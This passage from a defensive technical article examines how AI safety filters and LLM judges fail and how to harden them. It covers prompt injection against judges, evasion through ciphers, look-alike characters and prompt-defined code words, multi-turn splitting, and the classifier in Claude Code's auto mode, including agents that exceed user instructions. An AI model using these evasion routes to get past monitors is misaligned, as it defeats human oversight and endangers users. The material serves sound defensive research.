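These success rates are also not failure rates for an output filter, because the judges were grading quality and an attack counted as successful if it moved a score by two points or reversed a comparison. A two-point change might leave a harmful answer well above the blocking threshold. The attacker could also give the judge text directly, while someone attacking an output filter has to get the generator to reproduce it. In the 2025 paper, attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than attacks in the submitted text, but an outsider can normally change only the submitted text.

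The figures show that a plain instruction often worked. Developers who build a filter from a prompted model should therefore measure this weakness directly, as should anyone who uses a judge to score safety tests.

### Marking the text as data

The simplest defense is to put markers around the reviewed text and tell the judge to treat everything between them as data. This makes it clearer which instructions the judge should follow, but the markers are only tokens, so the judge can still follow an instruction between them. If the reviewed text contains a copy of the closing marker, the judge may also mistake what follows for the developer's instructions. The service can prevent this by removing or escaping any copies before it calls the judge.

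Some evidence suggests that layout matters. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of prompt template alone changed judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Templates differ in much more than their markers, so this result doesn't show how much the markers contribute. Still, a developer who edits a judge's prompt, even for an unrelated reason, should repeat the injection tests afterward.

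A stricter approach takes the decision away from any model that can follow instructions. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put secrets in a model's instructions and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Fixed rules in separate code checked each answer before release and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose tools they recommend for verifying such defenses.

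Code that checks for known strings can't obey an injected instruction, so it is a good choice for the few things a developer can specify exactly, such as passwords and customer records. A developer can't list every harmful answer in the same way. Maloyan describes a 2024 competition in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 guarded secrets behind written instructions, a rule-based filter and an LLM filter. The three layers reduced attack success from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. The task suited fixed rules because the developer knew exactly which secret to look for, but attackers still got past the rules by changing the form of the text.

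### Reading a score from token probabilities

When a judge writes its verdict, an attacker can influence several parts of it, including the reasoning and the final word. Using a numerical verdict doesn't solve this on its own. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) reports that attackers got the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails to lower its confidence score.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, let the judge write nothing. They ask a model to grade a user's request from 0 to 100 and read the probability it gives each number as its next token. The grade is the average of the numbers, weighted by these probabilities. The model does this twice, once for how malicious the request is ($s^{+}$) and once for how benign it is ($s^{-}$). SelfGrader combines the two grades:

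$$s^{+} = \sum_{v=0}^{100} v\,p^{+}(v), \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - s^{-}).$$

Here $p^{+}(v)$ is the probability of the number $v$ when the question is about malice, and $s^{-}$ uses the same sum for the question about benignness. SelfGrader keeps only the 20 most likely numbers in each sum. It blocks the request if $s$ is above 50. A request graded 80 for malice and 30 for benignness gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(70) = 75$, so SelfGrader blocks it.

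The two questions make crude steering harder, because text that pushes both grades toward the same number moves the combined score to the middle of the scale, not to the safe end. But the request is still in the same token stream as the grading instructions and can shift the probabilities.

Both questions matter for accuracy. With the older open model Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader let through 2.5% of requests from six kinds of jailbreak and flagged 1.9% of harmless ones. Removing the question about benignness raised the share of harmless requests flagged to 29.3%, and removing the question about malice let 48.5% of jailbreaks through. Removing the worked examples from the prompt let 70.3% through. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model. With Vicuna-13B, an older model that could use only the digits 0 to 9, SelfGrader let 18.5% of the jailbreaks through.

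Zhang and colleagues also tested SelfGrader on 300 prompt-injection cases. It let through 5.33% of them, compared with 100% for Llama Guard. But Llama Guard is a weak baseline here because it checks for harmful content, which an injected instruction need not contain. Prompt Guard, which checks for malicious prompts, let through only 0.33%. Even with no filter, the attacks succeeded in only four of the 300 cases (1.33%), so the test had little harm for any filter to prevent.

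Another test used an automated search for text that would push each filter toward its "allow" token. None of the attacks got past SelfGrader, but the added text also did little against the two other filters, which suggests that the search was weak. The search also targeted only one token, while SelfGrader's decision depends on two whole distributions. A convincing test would optimize the combined score directly.

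SelfGrader reads requests, so these figures don't measure its performance as an output filter. A developer could ask the same two questions about an answer, but would need to measure the error rates again. By default, SelfGrader also uses the same model as generator and judge, an arrangement that McCauley and Schulz criticized in OpenAI's framework. A separate judge model would use more memory but might be less likely to fail on the same text.

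### Asking several different judges

If an instruction works on one model but not another, a vote among different models should reduce the damage. Maloyan compared these committees with three defenses that need less compute, using the adaptive attack that had succeeded against Gemma-3-4B 73.8% of the time.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 63.7% |
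| Check for improbable text | 58.4% |
| All three together | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

The committee of seven needs about seven times as much computation. If its members run in parallel, the user waits only slightly longer (Maloyan puts the added delay at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Voting alone can't explain the improvement. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges independently with probability $q$. It wins the vote if it fools at least four:

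$$P(\text{committee fooled}) = \sum_{j=4}^{7} \binom{7}{j} q^{j}(1-q)^{7-j}.$$

With $q = 0.738$, the rate for Gemma-3-4B, the committee would fail about 92% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Even with GPT-4's rate of 45.7%, it would fail about 41% of the time. A committee of independent members would fail 19.3% of the time only if each member failed on about 35% of the attacks.

Maloyan suggests that attacks developed against one model only partly carry over to others. Attacks transferred between the open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. In preliminary tests, committees drawn from a single model family gained much less, which fits this explanation. The benefit from poor transfer would shrink if an attacker could query the whole committee and target the majority vote instead of one member.

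A safety filter can block an answer on a single flag instead of a majority vote, so that the attacker has to fool every member of the committee. With seven independent judges and $q = 0.35$, that would happen in 0.06% of attempts. But if each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the committee would flag up to 6.8% of them. As a compromise, the committee in Maloyan's design decides by majority but sends cases with low agreement to a person. This works for a company reviewing documents, but not for a chat service that must answer in seconds.

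### Withholding text that could persuade the judge

Claude Code's auto mode keeps much of the persuasive text away from the judge. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and change files on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission first, but users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted to act as a judge. This classifier reviews actions rather than answers, but it faces the same problem of hostile text as an output filter.

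Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

For each of these actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. The service removes two other kinds of text:

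- **The agent's prose.** An agent that wants to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge the action without reading the agent's case for it.
- **Tool results.** These include web pages, files and command output, which is where an outsider's instructions usually enter. If a malicious file gets the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier never reads the file. It sees only an attempt to send passwords that the user didn't ask for.

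Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the classifier also saw the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic suspects the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

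Withholding tool results leaves the classifier with less evidence for judging the agent's actions. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against injection.

An injection can still influence the classifier in this design by taking control of the agent, which writes the tool calls the classifier reads. Anthropic therefore scans tool results before the agent sees them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Anthropic also instructs the classifier to work out what a command would actually do, whatever it appears to be.

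A hijacked main agent could also make its own idea look authorized by delegating it to a subagent, because the subagent's classifier receives the task as if it were a message from the user. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

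A chat service can copy only part of this design. Auto mode treats the user as the source of authority, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so an exchange classifier reads text the attacker wrote directly. The filter must also read the answer, since that is the text it has to judge. The service can still withhold from the filter the generator's private reasoning and any retrieved documents it doesn't need.

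### Two stages and their errors

The auto mode classifier is a cascade with the same model at both stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
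|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions the first has flagged, so it reduces false positives and adds misses. Here it cut false positives from about 850 to 40. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

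In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt. None of the three sets was designed to measure how often text addressed to the classifier succeeds.

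When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. This makes false positives less disruptive, but it also gives a hijacked agent feedback about the filter. Auto mode limits these attempts by bringing in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### The August 2026 results

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares it with human review. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is large. They also became less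 attentive as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught.

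Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. This restores some of the context the classifier lost when Anthropic withheld tool results. A filter can safely use such facts if trusted software looks them up, because the agent then can't describe them in its own favor. Anthropic also created a category of actions the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the user's systems, so apparent consent should no longer matter for those actions.

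Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so the test could show almost no benefit from the classifier. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode's classifier. The effect of an automatic reviewer was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review.

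## Making sure the filter can read what the model writes

A filter that ignores every instruction in an answer can still pass harmful content if it can't decipher the text. The generator may write in an encoding, such as a cipher or letters from another alphabet. A capable filter could decode such an answer without seeing the prompt, because the answer contains everything needed to read it. The generator may also use ordinary words that the prompt has redefined, such as harmless names that stand for chemicals. A filter that reads only the answer can't look up those meanings, however capable it is.

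Cunningham and colleagues found that both kinds of disguise could get past Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. To catch the first kind, a filter needs to be better at reading disguised text, and to catch the second, it needs more context.

### Encodings that a small filter can't read

A service runs its output filter on every answer, so the filter is usually a much smaller model than the generator. The generator may then be able to write in an encoding that the filter can't read. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested this on two open filters, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They put 100 harmful prompts through 19 reversible encodings and always told the filter which encoding was used.

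| Form of the 100 harmful prompts | Llama Guard 3 blocked | WildGuard blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Twelve ciphers and byte encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

Full-width letters are wide versions of Latin letters, used in East Asian typesetting. Two of the three encodings not shown here got every prompt past both filters.

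The filters passed almost everything written in the ciphers, probably because they couldn't read it. Zhang and colleagues asked the general-purpose model underlying each filter to decode the prompts and write them out. Llama Guard's underlying model recovered nothing in 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's recovered nothing in 14. If the filters can't decode those encodings either, training them on more examples of harmful and harmless requests won't help with those encodings.

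Training might help where a filter reads the text but doesn't act on it. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of harmful content in the filters' activations when the text contained invisible characters. They found such signs in about 8 of 100 prompts that Llama Guard passed and 7 of 100 that WildGuard passed. This shows that the information was present in those cases, but the filter may not have been able to use it.

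Some of the high block rates also overstate how well the filters could read the text. Llama Guard, for example, blocked 53 of 100 harmless prompts in full-width letters, compared with 23 in plain text. These prompts covered the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so the block rates for harmless prompts would be lower in ordinary traffic. The study tested English prompts, not answers, so a buyer would have to repeat it on answers to learn how an output filter performs.

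A mild disguise can get an answer past a crude filter. In January 2025, The Spectator Australia's *How to outsmart DeepSeek* reported that the filter in DeepSeek's app overwrote a plainly spelled reply but let the answer through when the spelling was altered. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek and four other services in March 2025. They traced the blocking to filters outside the models and found that these filters worked much less consistently on answers than on prompts. The filters enforced political censorship, but a safety filter that matches words would also be vulnerable to altered spelling.

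### Normalizing and decoding

The easiest remedy is to normalize the text, converting variant characters to a standard form before the filter reads it. A Unicode procedure called NFKC turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. Applying it would probably have given WildGuard nearly the same text that WildGuard blocked 99 times out of 100. Look-alike letters from different alphabets need a separate conversion table, and invisible characters need a rule that removes them.

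Each of these steps can damage legitimate text. Replacing the Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones garbles Russian. Removing invisible characters changes the spelling of Persian, which uses one of them to keep neighboring letters from joining. NFKC turns 10² into 102. In program code, an invisible character may be the bug the user is asking about. The service should therefore normalize a copy for the filter and show the user the original. The damage then affects users only if it makes the filter flag harmless text.

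The next step is for software to find stretches of the answer that fit a known encoding, decode them and send the result to the filter. It repeats this in case the decoded text is itself encoded, with limits on the number of rounds and the size of the output. Zhang and colleagues say that DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that decodes prompts before classifying them, fixes much of this weakness in filters.

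The service can then block the answer if any version looks harmful:

$$s = \max\{f(R),\ f(N(R)),\ f(D(R))\}.$$

Here $f$ is the filter's score, $R$ the original answer, $N(R)$ the normalized copy and $D(R)$ the decoded one. The filter also checks the original in case a conversion destroys the evidence. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, checking three versions could raise that rate to 0.3%. The real increase should be smaller, because most answers contain nothing to convert, so all three versions are the same.

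Decoding mainly affects people who work with code. The answers they get often contain keys, compressed data or images written as long strings of letters and digits, and most of these decode to meaningless bytes that a filter may misjudge. People with a legitimate reason to use an encoding usually lose only a little time. But a security analyst studying encoded malware, for example, may find that the filter now blocks work it could not read before.

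An answer in a rare language can get past a filter trained mostly on English, just as an encoded answer can. The system can translate the answer before filtering it, as it would decode encoded text, but a poor translation can hide harmful content or make innocent text look suspicious.

Decoding software also recognizes only the encodings its developers included. An attacker can make one up and explain it to the generator.

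### Using a stronger reader, and withholding what remains

To read an answer in an unfamiliar encoding, a filter has to work out the pattern. A larger model helps, as does letting it reason before it decides. An LLM judge can write out the decoded text first, which a classifier that produces its score in one pass can't do. But a judge that decodes an answer may also find instructions in it, so the service has to test the judge again for prompt injection.

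Using a stronger filter on all traffic would waste computation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers two open reasoning models that judge text against a written policy. On an older moderation test set, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models both had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform them. The extra capability is most useful for text that the ordinary filter can't read, so a cascade that passes only that text to the stronger filter makes sense.

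Programmers and speakers of rare languages would wait longer under this arrangement because more of their answers would go to the second filter, but that filter should make fewer mistakes about those answers. This is the only one of the four defenses likely to improve service for these users as well as protection against jailbreaks.

Some text will remain unreadable. Filters like the two in the study pass such text by default, so the service needs a separate rule if it wants to withhold it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a cheap way to recognize it, using the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which gives a string its own token only if the string appeared often enough in the training text. An enciphered passage contains few common strings, so it breaks into more and shorter tokens. The test measures

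$$\text{characters per token} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

Suppose an English passage of 600 characters takes 140 tokens, or 4.3 characters per token. If an enciphered version of the same length takes 300 tokens, or 2.0 characters per token, a threshold of 3 would separate them. The service needs no additional model and doesn't have to know which cipher the generator used.

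But a low ratio shows only that the text is unusual for that tokenizer. Program code full of symbols, lists of chemical identifiers and text in languages with little training data can all have low ratios. A single threshold could cut speakers of some languages off from the service. A fairer system would set a separate threshold for each language and type of content, based on ratios measured in real traffic, and would send low-ratio text to a stronger filter before withholding anything.

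Withholding answers the filter can't read is hardest on people who need encoded output, such as a developer embedding an image in a web page. The service can often avoid the problem by having ordinary software do the encoding after the filter has approved the plain version. It can also withhold only the unreadable part of an answer.

None of these four defenses does much against substitute words, because an answer that uses such words is already in normal characters, contains nothing to decode and has an ordinary number of characters per token.

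### When the prompt holds the key

Suppose two users receive identical answers. One asked an innocent question, while the other had first told the generator to use certain words as code for something dangerous. A filter that reads only the answer must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Training the filter better can't fix this, because the difference between the two cases isn't in the answer.

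A filter that can't decode an answer can only estimate how often answers like it are harmful. If one in 10,000 is, blocking them all would turn away 9,999 innocent users for each attacker, so the filter will usually let them through. A capable filter might notice that a coded answer contains steps that make no sense for its apparent subject, but an attacker can keep adjusting the wording until nothing looks out of place.

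An exchange classifier deals with this by reading the answer as part of the conversation. In Anthropic's design it works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the user's prompt before the generator answers, and can block it at that point.
2. The service keeps the results of that reading in a cache, so the classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again at every check.
3. As the generator writes, the classifier reads the new tokens in small batches, as a continuation of the same conversation.
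4. After each batch it scores the whole exchange so far. If the score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer.

The classifier can now connect a word in the answer with the meaning the prompt gave it. It can also catch requests scattered in pieces through the prompt that an earlier check of the prompt missed. Cunningham and colleagues found that such requests often became detectable once the generator began to answer, because it put the pieces back together. Their ordinary input classifier did this well without special training on exchanges.

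The generator usually has to learn the substitute words from something it has read, such as the latest message, an earlier turn, an uploaded file or a stored memory. A filter that reads less than the generator does can miss the text that explains what those words mean.

### Anthropic's comparison

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack two systems, one with separate input and output classifiers and one with only an exchange classifier. The attackers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

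| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Queries per vulnerability | 53,000 | 113,000 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Attackers needed about twice as many queries to find a high-risk vulnerability in the exchange system, though the counts are too small to measure the improvement precisely. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack, and participants reported their own times. The rates are closer for attacks that answered all eight questions, at one per 174,000 queries and one per 226,000. The exchange classifier also refused about half as much production traffic, so the added protection didn't come from refusing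 more traffic.

The design doesn't isolate the effect of context. In the older system, a smaller model read the answers, while in the exchange system a model fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku read them together with the prompts. Either the larger model or the added context could have caused the improvement. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to test the larger model on answers alone. The systems also protected different generators, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

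The 50% increase in cost doesn't apply to every service. Anthropic already ran a classifier on every prompt, and the increase came from using a larger model on the answers. A company that filters only answers would have to pay to filter prompts too. In Anthropic's 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic, that would have meant filtering about 33 times as much text. Caching would save some of this processing in conversations with several turns.

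Anthropic then reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them on to it. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 28% as much compute as the separate classifiers. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as with the single exchange classifier. None of these got the model to answer all the target questions in enough detail, but experts outside the paid program did build universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

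### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising its output makes the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the output, and to 49% under another.

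The questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

This spread matters because attackers can choose their method. If every disguise did as much damage as the first, attackers would gain little when a filter missed a few of them. But the model kept a useful part of its knowledge under the second, and an attacker who finds a method like that can reuse it. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage.

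Filter maintainers should therefore measure how well the generator performs under each disguise the filter misses, and first fix the gaps where performance falls least. They should repeat the measurements when the generator changes, since Claude Opus 4 is a 2025 model and a stronger one may perform better under the same disguises.

Neither attack depended on words whose meanings were explained only in the prompt, so the results don't show how much performance the generator would lose by using substitute words. The loss could be smaller, because the generator still writes normal sentences. Some of the measured loss may also have come from piecing together the question rather than from disguising the answer.

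### What Google and OpenAI have described

Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, seems to have a filter that uses context. *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)* (2026), an article by the software vendor Future AGI, describes real-time screening that reads the conversation for signs of cyber and biological misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on safeguards that act while the model runs and on resistance to attacks in both areas. The vendor's brief description is weak evidence, and it is unclear from it whether the filter judges each answer together with the prompt. Google's earlier paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the safeguards Google deployed.

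OpenAI has used a filter with two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Substitute words are a particular danger to a topic check because they change what the answer appears to be about. If the first tier reads only the answer, the second may never receive it. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify how much of the conversation either tier reads, and a customer assessing any tiered filter should ask this about every tier.

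### How much context to give the filter

Showing the filter this context is risky because the attacker wrote much of it and can use it to address the filter directly. Claude Code's auto mode limits a similar risk by withholding tool results from its classifier, but this makes the classifier worse at interpreting some actions.

Having the filter read only the answer makes sense when the forbidden content is recognizable in any setting, such as passwords and customer records. It is also safer when the filter is a prompted LLM judge that often follows injected instructions, or when prompts contain many documents from strangers.

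An exchange classifier is a better fit when the filter is a trained classifier, the subject is technical enough that renaming ingredients or steps can hide the harm, and the main worry is a few determined attackers. In Anthropic's comparison, the exchange classifier held up better than the separate classifiers, even though participants could address it directly through their prompts. This suggests that the larger model and added context helped more than the greater exposure hurt. The reverse could be true for a prompted judge, so its developer should test it with and without the conversation.

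A service can also run both filters and block an answer if either flags it. The attacker then has to disguise the answer from the filter that receives only the answer and also mislead the exchange classifier, which receives the explanation of the disguise too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this combination but tested the exchange classifier alone. Running both would take more computation and probably produce more false positives. A company that can run both on only part of its traffic should choose that part by product or account type rather than by topic, because substitute words can change the apparent topic.

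## Covering long conversations and long outputs

An exchange classifier can use only the parts of a conversation it receives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, could take about a million tokens at once, while most filters were trained on short text. A long conversation may not fit in the filter's context window (the most text a model can read at once), or the service may cut part of it to save compute. The filter may judge pieces separately without connecting them. Even if it reads everything, it may average a short harmful passage with so much harmless text that the passage barely affects the result. A user can also split a harmful project across several turns, none of which looks harmful alone.

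### Truncation and overlapping windows

The simplest way to fit a long text into a short window is to truncate it. The filter then loses either the context that explains the latest message, if the service drops the beginning, or the latest message, if it drops the end. The generator still reads the missing text, so an attacker who learns where the cut falls can exploit it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its open filter for user prompts, gives the context windows of most guard models as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. HaloGuard's own training examples were at most 1,200 tokens long. In Anthropic's 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was about 16 times that maximum.

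HaloGuard handles longer inputs with a sliding window. The service divides the input into windows of $W$ tokens, each starting $S$ tokens after the previous one ($S$ is the stride). The filter judges every window separately, and the service flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. An input of $N$ tokens, longer than one window, takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{N-W}{S} \right\rceil + 1$$

passes, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the report's example, a 10,000-token input with 4,096-token windows and a 2,048-token stride takes four. They cover tokens 1 to 4,096, 2,049 to 6,144, 4,097 to 8,192 and 6,145 to 10,000.

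The windows overlap because a harmful passage might otherwise be split between two of them. With this stride, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens falls entirely inside at least one window. Because of the overlap, the filter has to read about 16,100 tokens instead of 10,000. As a conversation grows, the service can keep its verdicts on the old windows and check only those that contain new text.

Astroware recommends sliding windows mainly for monitoring after the fact, because the extra passes take time. Used that way, they can help a company find abuse, but they don't stop the answer from reaching the user. The example also uses windows more than three times as long as any text in HaloGuard's training data. Windows of 1,200 tokens with a stride of 600 would stay within the training length, but would take 16 passes.

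The report says that sliding windows also catch harmful requests that a user has scattered through a long text. They can do so when enough pieces land in the same window. But if every window looks harmless, the combined verdict is harmless too, however much the windows overlap. A summary of the whole text could help the filter connect the pieces, though *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a summary can leave out the detail that matters.

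### Averages and maximums

A filter that can read the whole text still has to turn many scores into one verdict. Suppose it scores each token, with positive scores for harmful text, and blocks anything with an overall score above zero. A 100,000-token text contains one harmful passage of 200 tokens, each scoring +5. The other 99,800 tokens score −2. The mean is

$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 99{,}800 \times (-2)}{100{,}000} = -1.986,$$

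almost the same as for a text with no harmful passage. The mean would become positive only if the harmful passage grew to about 28,600 tokens. If the filter instead averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, the score is +5, and adding more harmless text doesn't lower it.

Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a false alarm. If each of $n$ windows has a false-alarm probability of $q$, and the errors are independent, then

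$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

A 100,000-token text has about 100,000 ten-token windows. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 9.5% of harmless texts of that length. The real rate should be lower, because neighboring windows share nine of their ten tokens and their false alarms tend to occur together. But a threshold that works for short messages can be much too sensitive for long ones.

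In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector of malicious prompts. It reads only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer inputs into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score. The detector flagged 17% of the harmless cases in public test sets, but 71% of those in a set of records of AI agents at work, some of them 32,000 tokens long. The records also differ from the public cases in content, so length may explain only part of the increase.

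### Google DeepMind's long-context tests

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several ways of combining scores. The study covers only input monitoring, so its error rates don't apply directly to a filter that reads answers. But an exchange classifier also has to read long inputs, and long outputs raise the same problem of combining scores.

The researchers inserted requests for help with cyberattacks into long prompts filled with program code. They placed each request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. For comparison, they built harmless prompts of the same kind, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They tested prompted Gemini models and activation probes on the generator. They trained all but one of the probes in the table below without long inputs. The last two columns cover multi-turn conversations.

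| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 14.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Selected rolling probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
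| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Rolling probe with 20 heads, maximum used only in testing | 0.0% | 6.53% | 15.44% | 24.59% |
| Attention probe, maximum used only in testing | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack, as the averaging example would suggest. The attention probe also takes an average but gives more weight to tokens that seem important. The extra weight has a limited effect. Even if each harmful token in the earlier example had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the average would still be −0.83, and in a 900,000-token text it would be −1.85.

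The probe the researchers selected for further work calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Each token is now weighted against only nine neighbors instead of the whole text. The probe combines scores this way in each of ten parallel parts, called heads.

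An attention probe trained on long inputs did slightly better, so the ordinary design can work with the right training data. But this training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

Three designs missed no long attacks but differed widely in false alarms. On the 812 harmless long prompts, the rolling probe with 20 heads raised 53 false alarms, the attention probe with a maximum raised 357, and the maximum probe raised 667. The researchers chose the thresholds using short prompts, so higher thresholds for long ones might have made the last two usable, though probably with more misses. They also warn that many of their results have wide margins of error, so small differences between the better designs may not mean much.

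### Harm that builds over several turns

The multi-turn attacks began with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and became openly malicious. The selected rolling probe missed more than a quarter of them, over eight times its miss rate on long single prompts. A probe trained on long inputs missed 29.34%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many, but it flagged almost a fifth of harmless conversations on similar subjects. The two filters with the lowest miss rates flagged more than 70% of those harmless conversations.

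More training data might help, because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. But these attacks all became explicit in the end, and a project in which every turn looks ordinary would be harder to detect.

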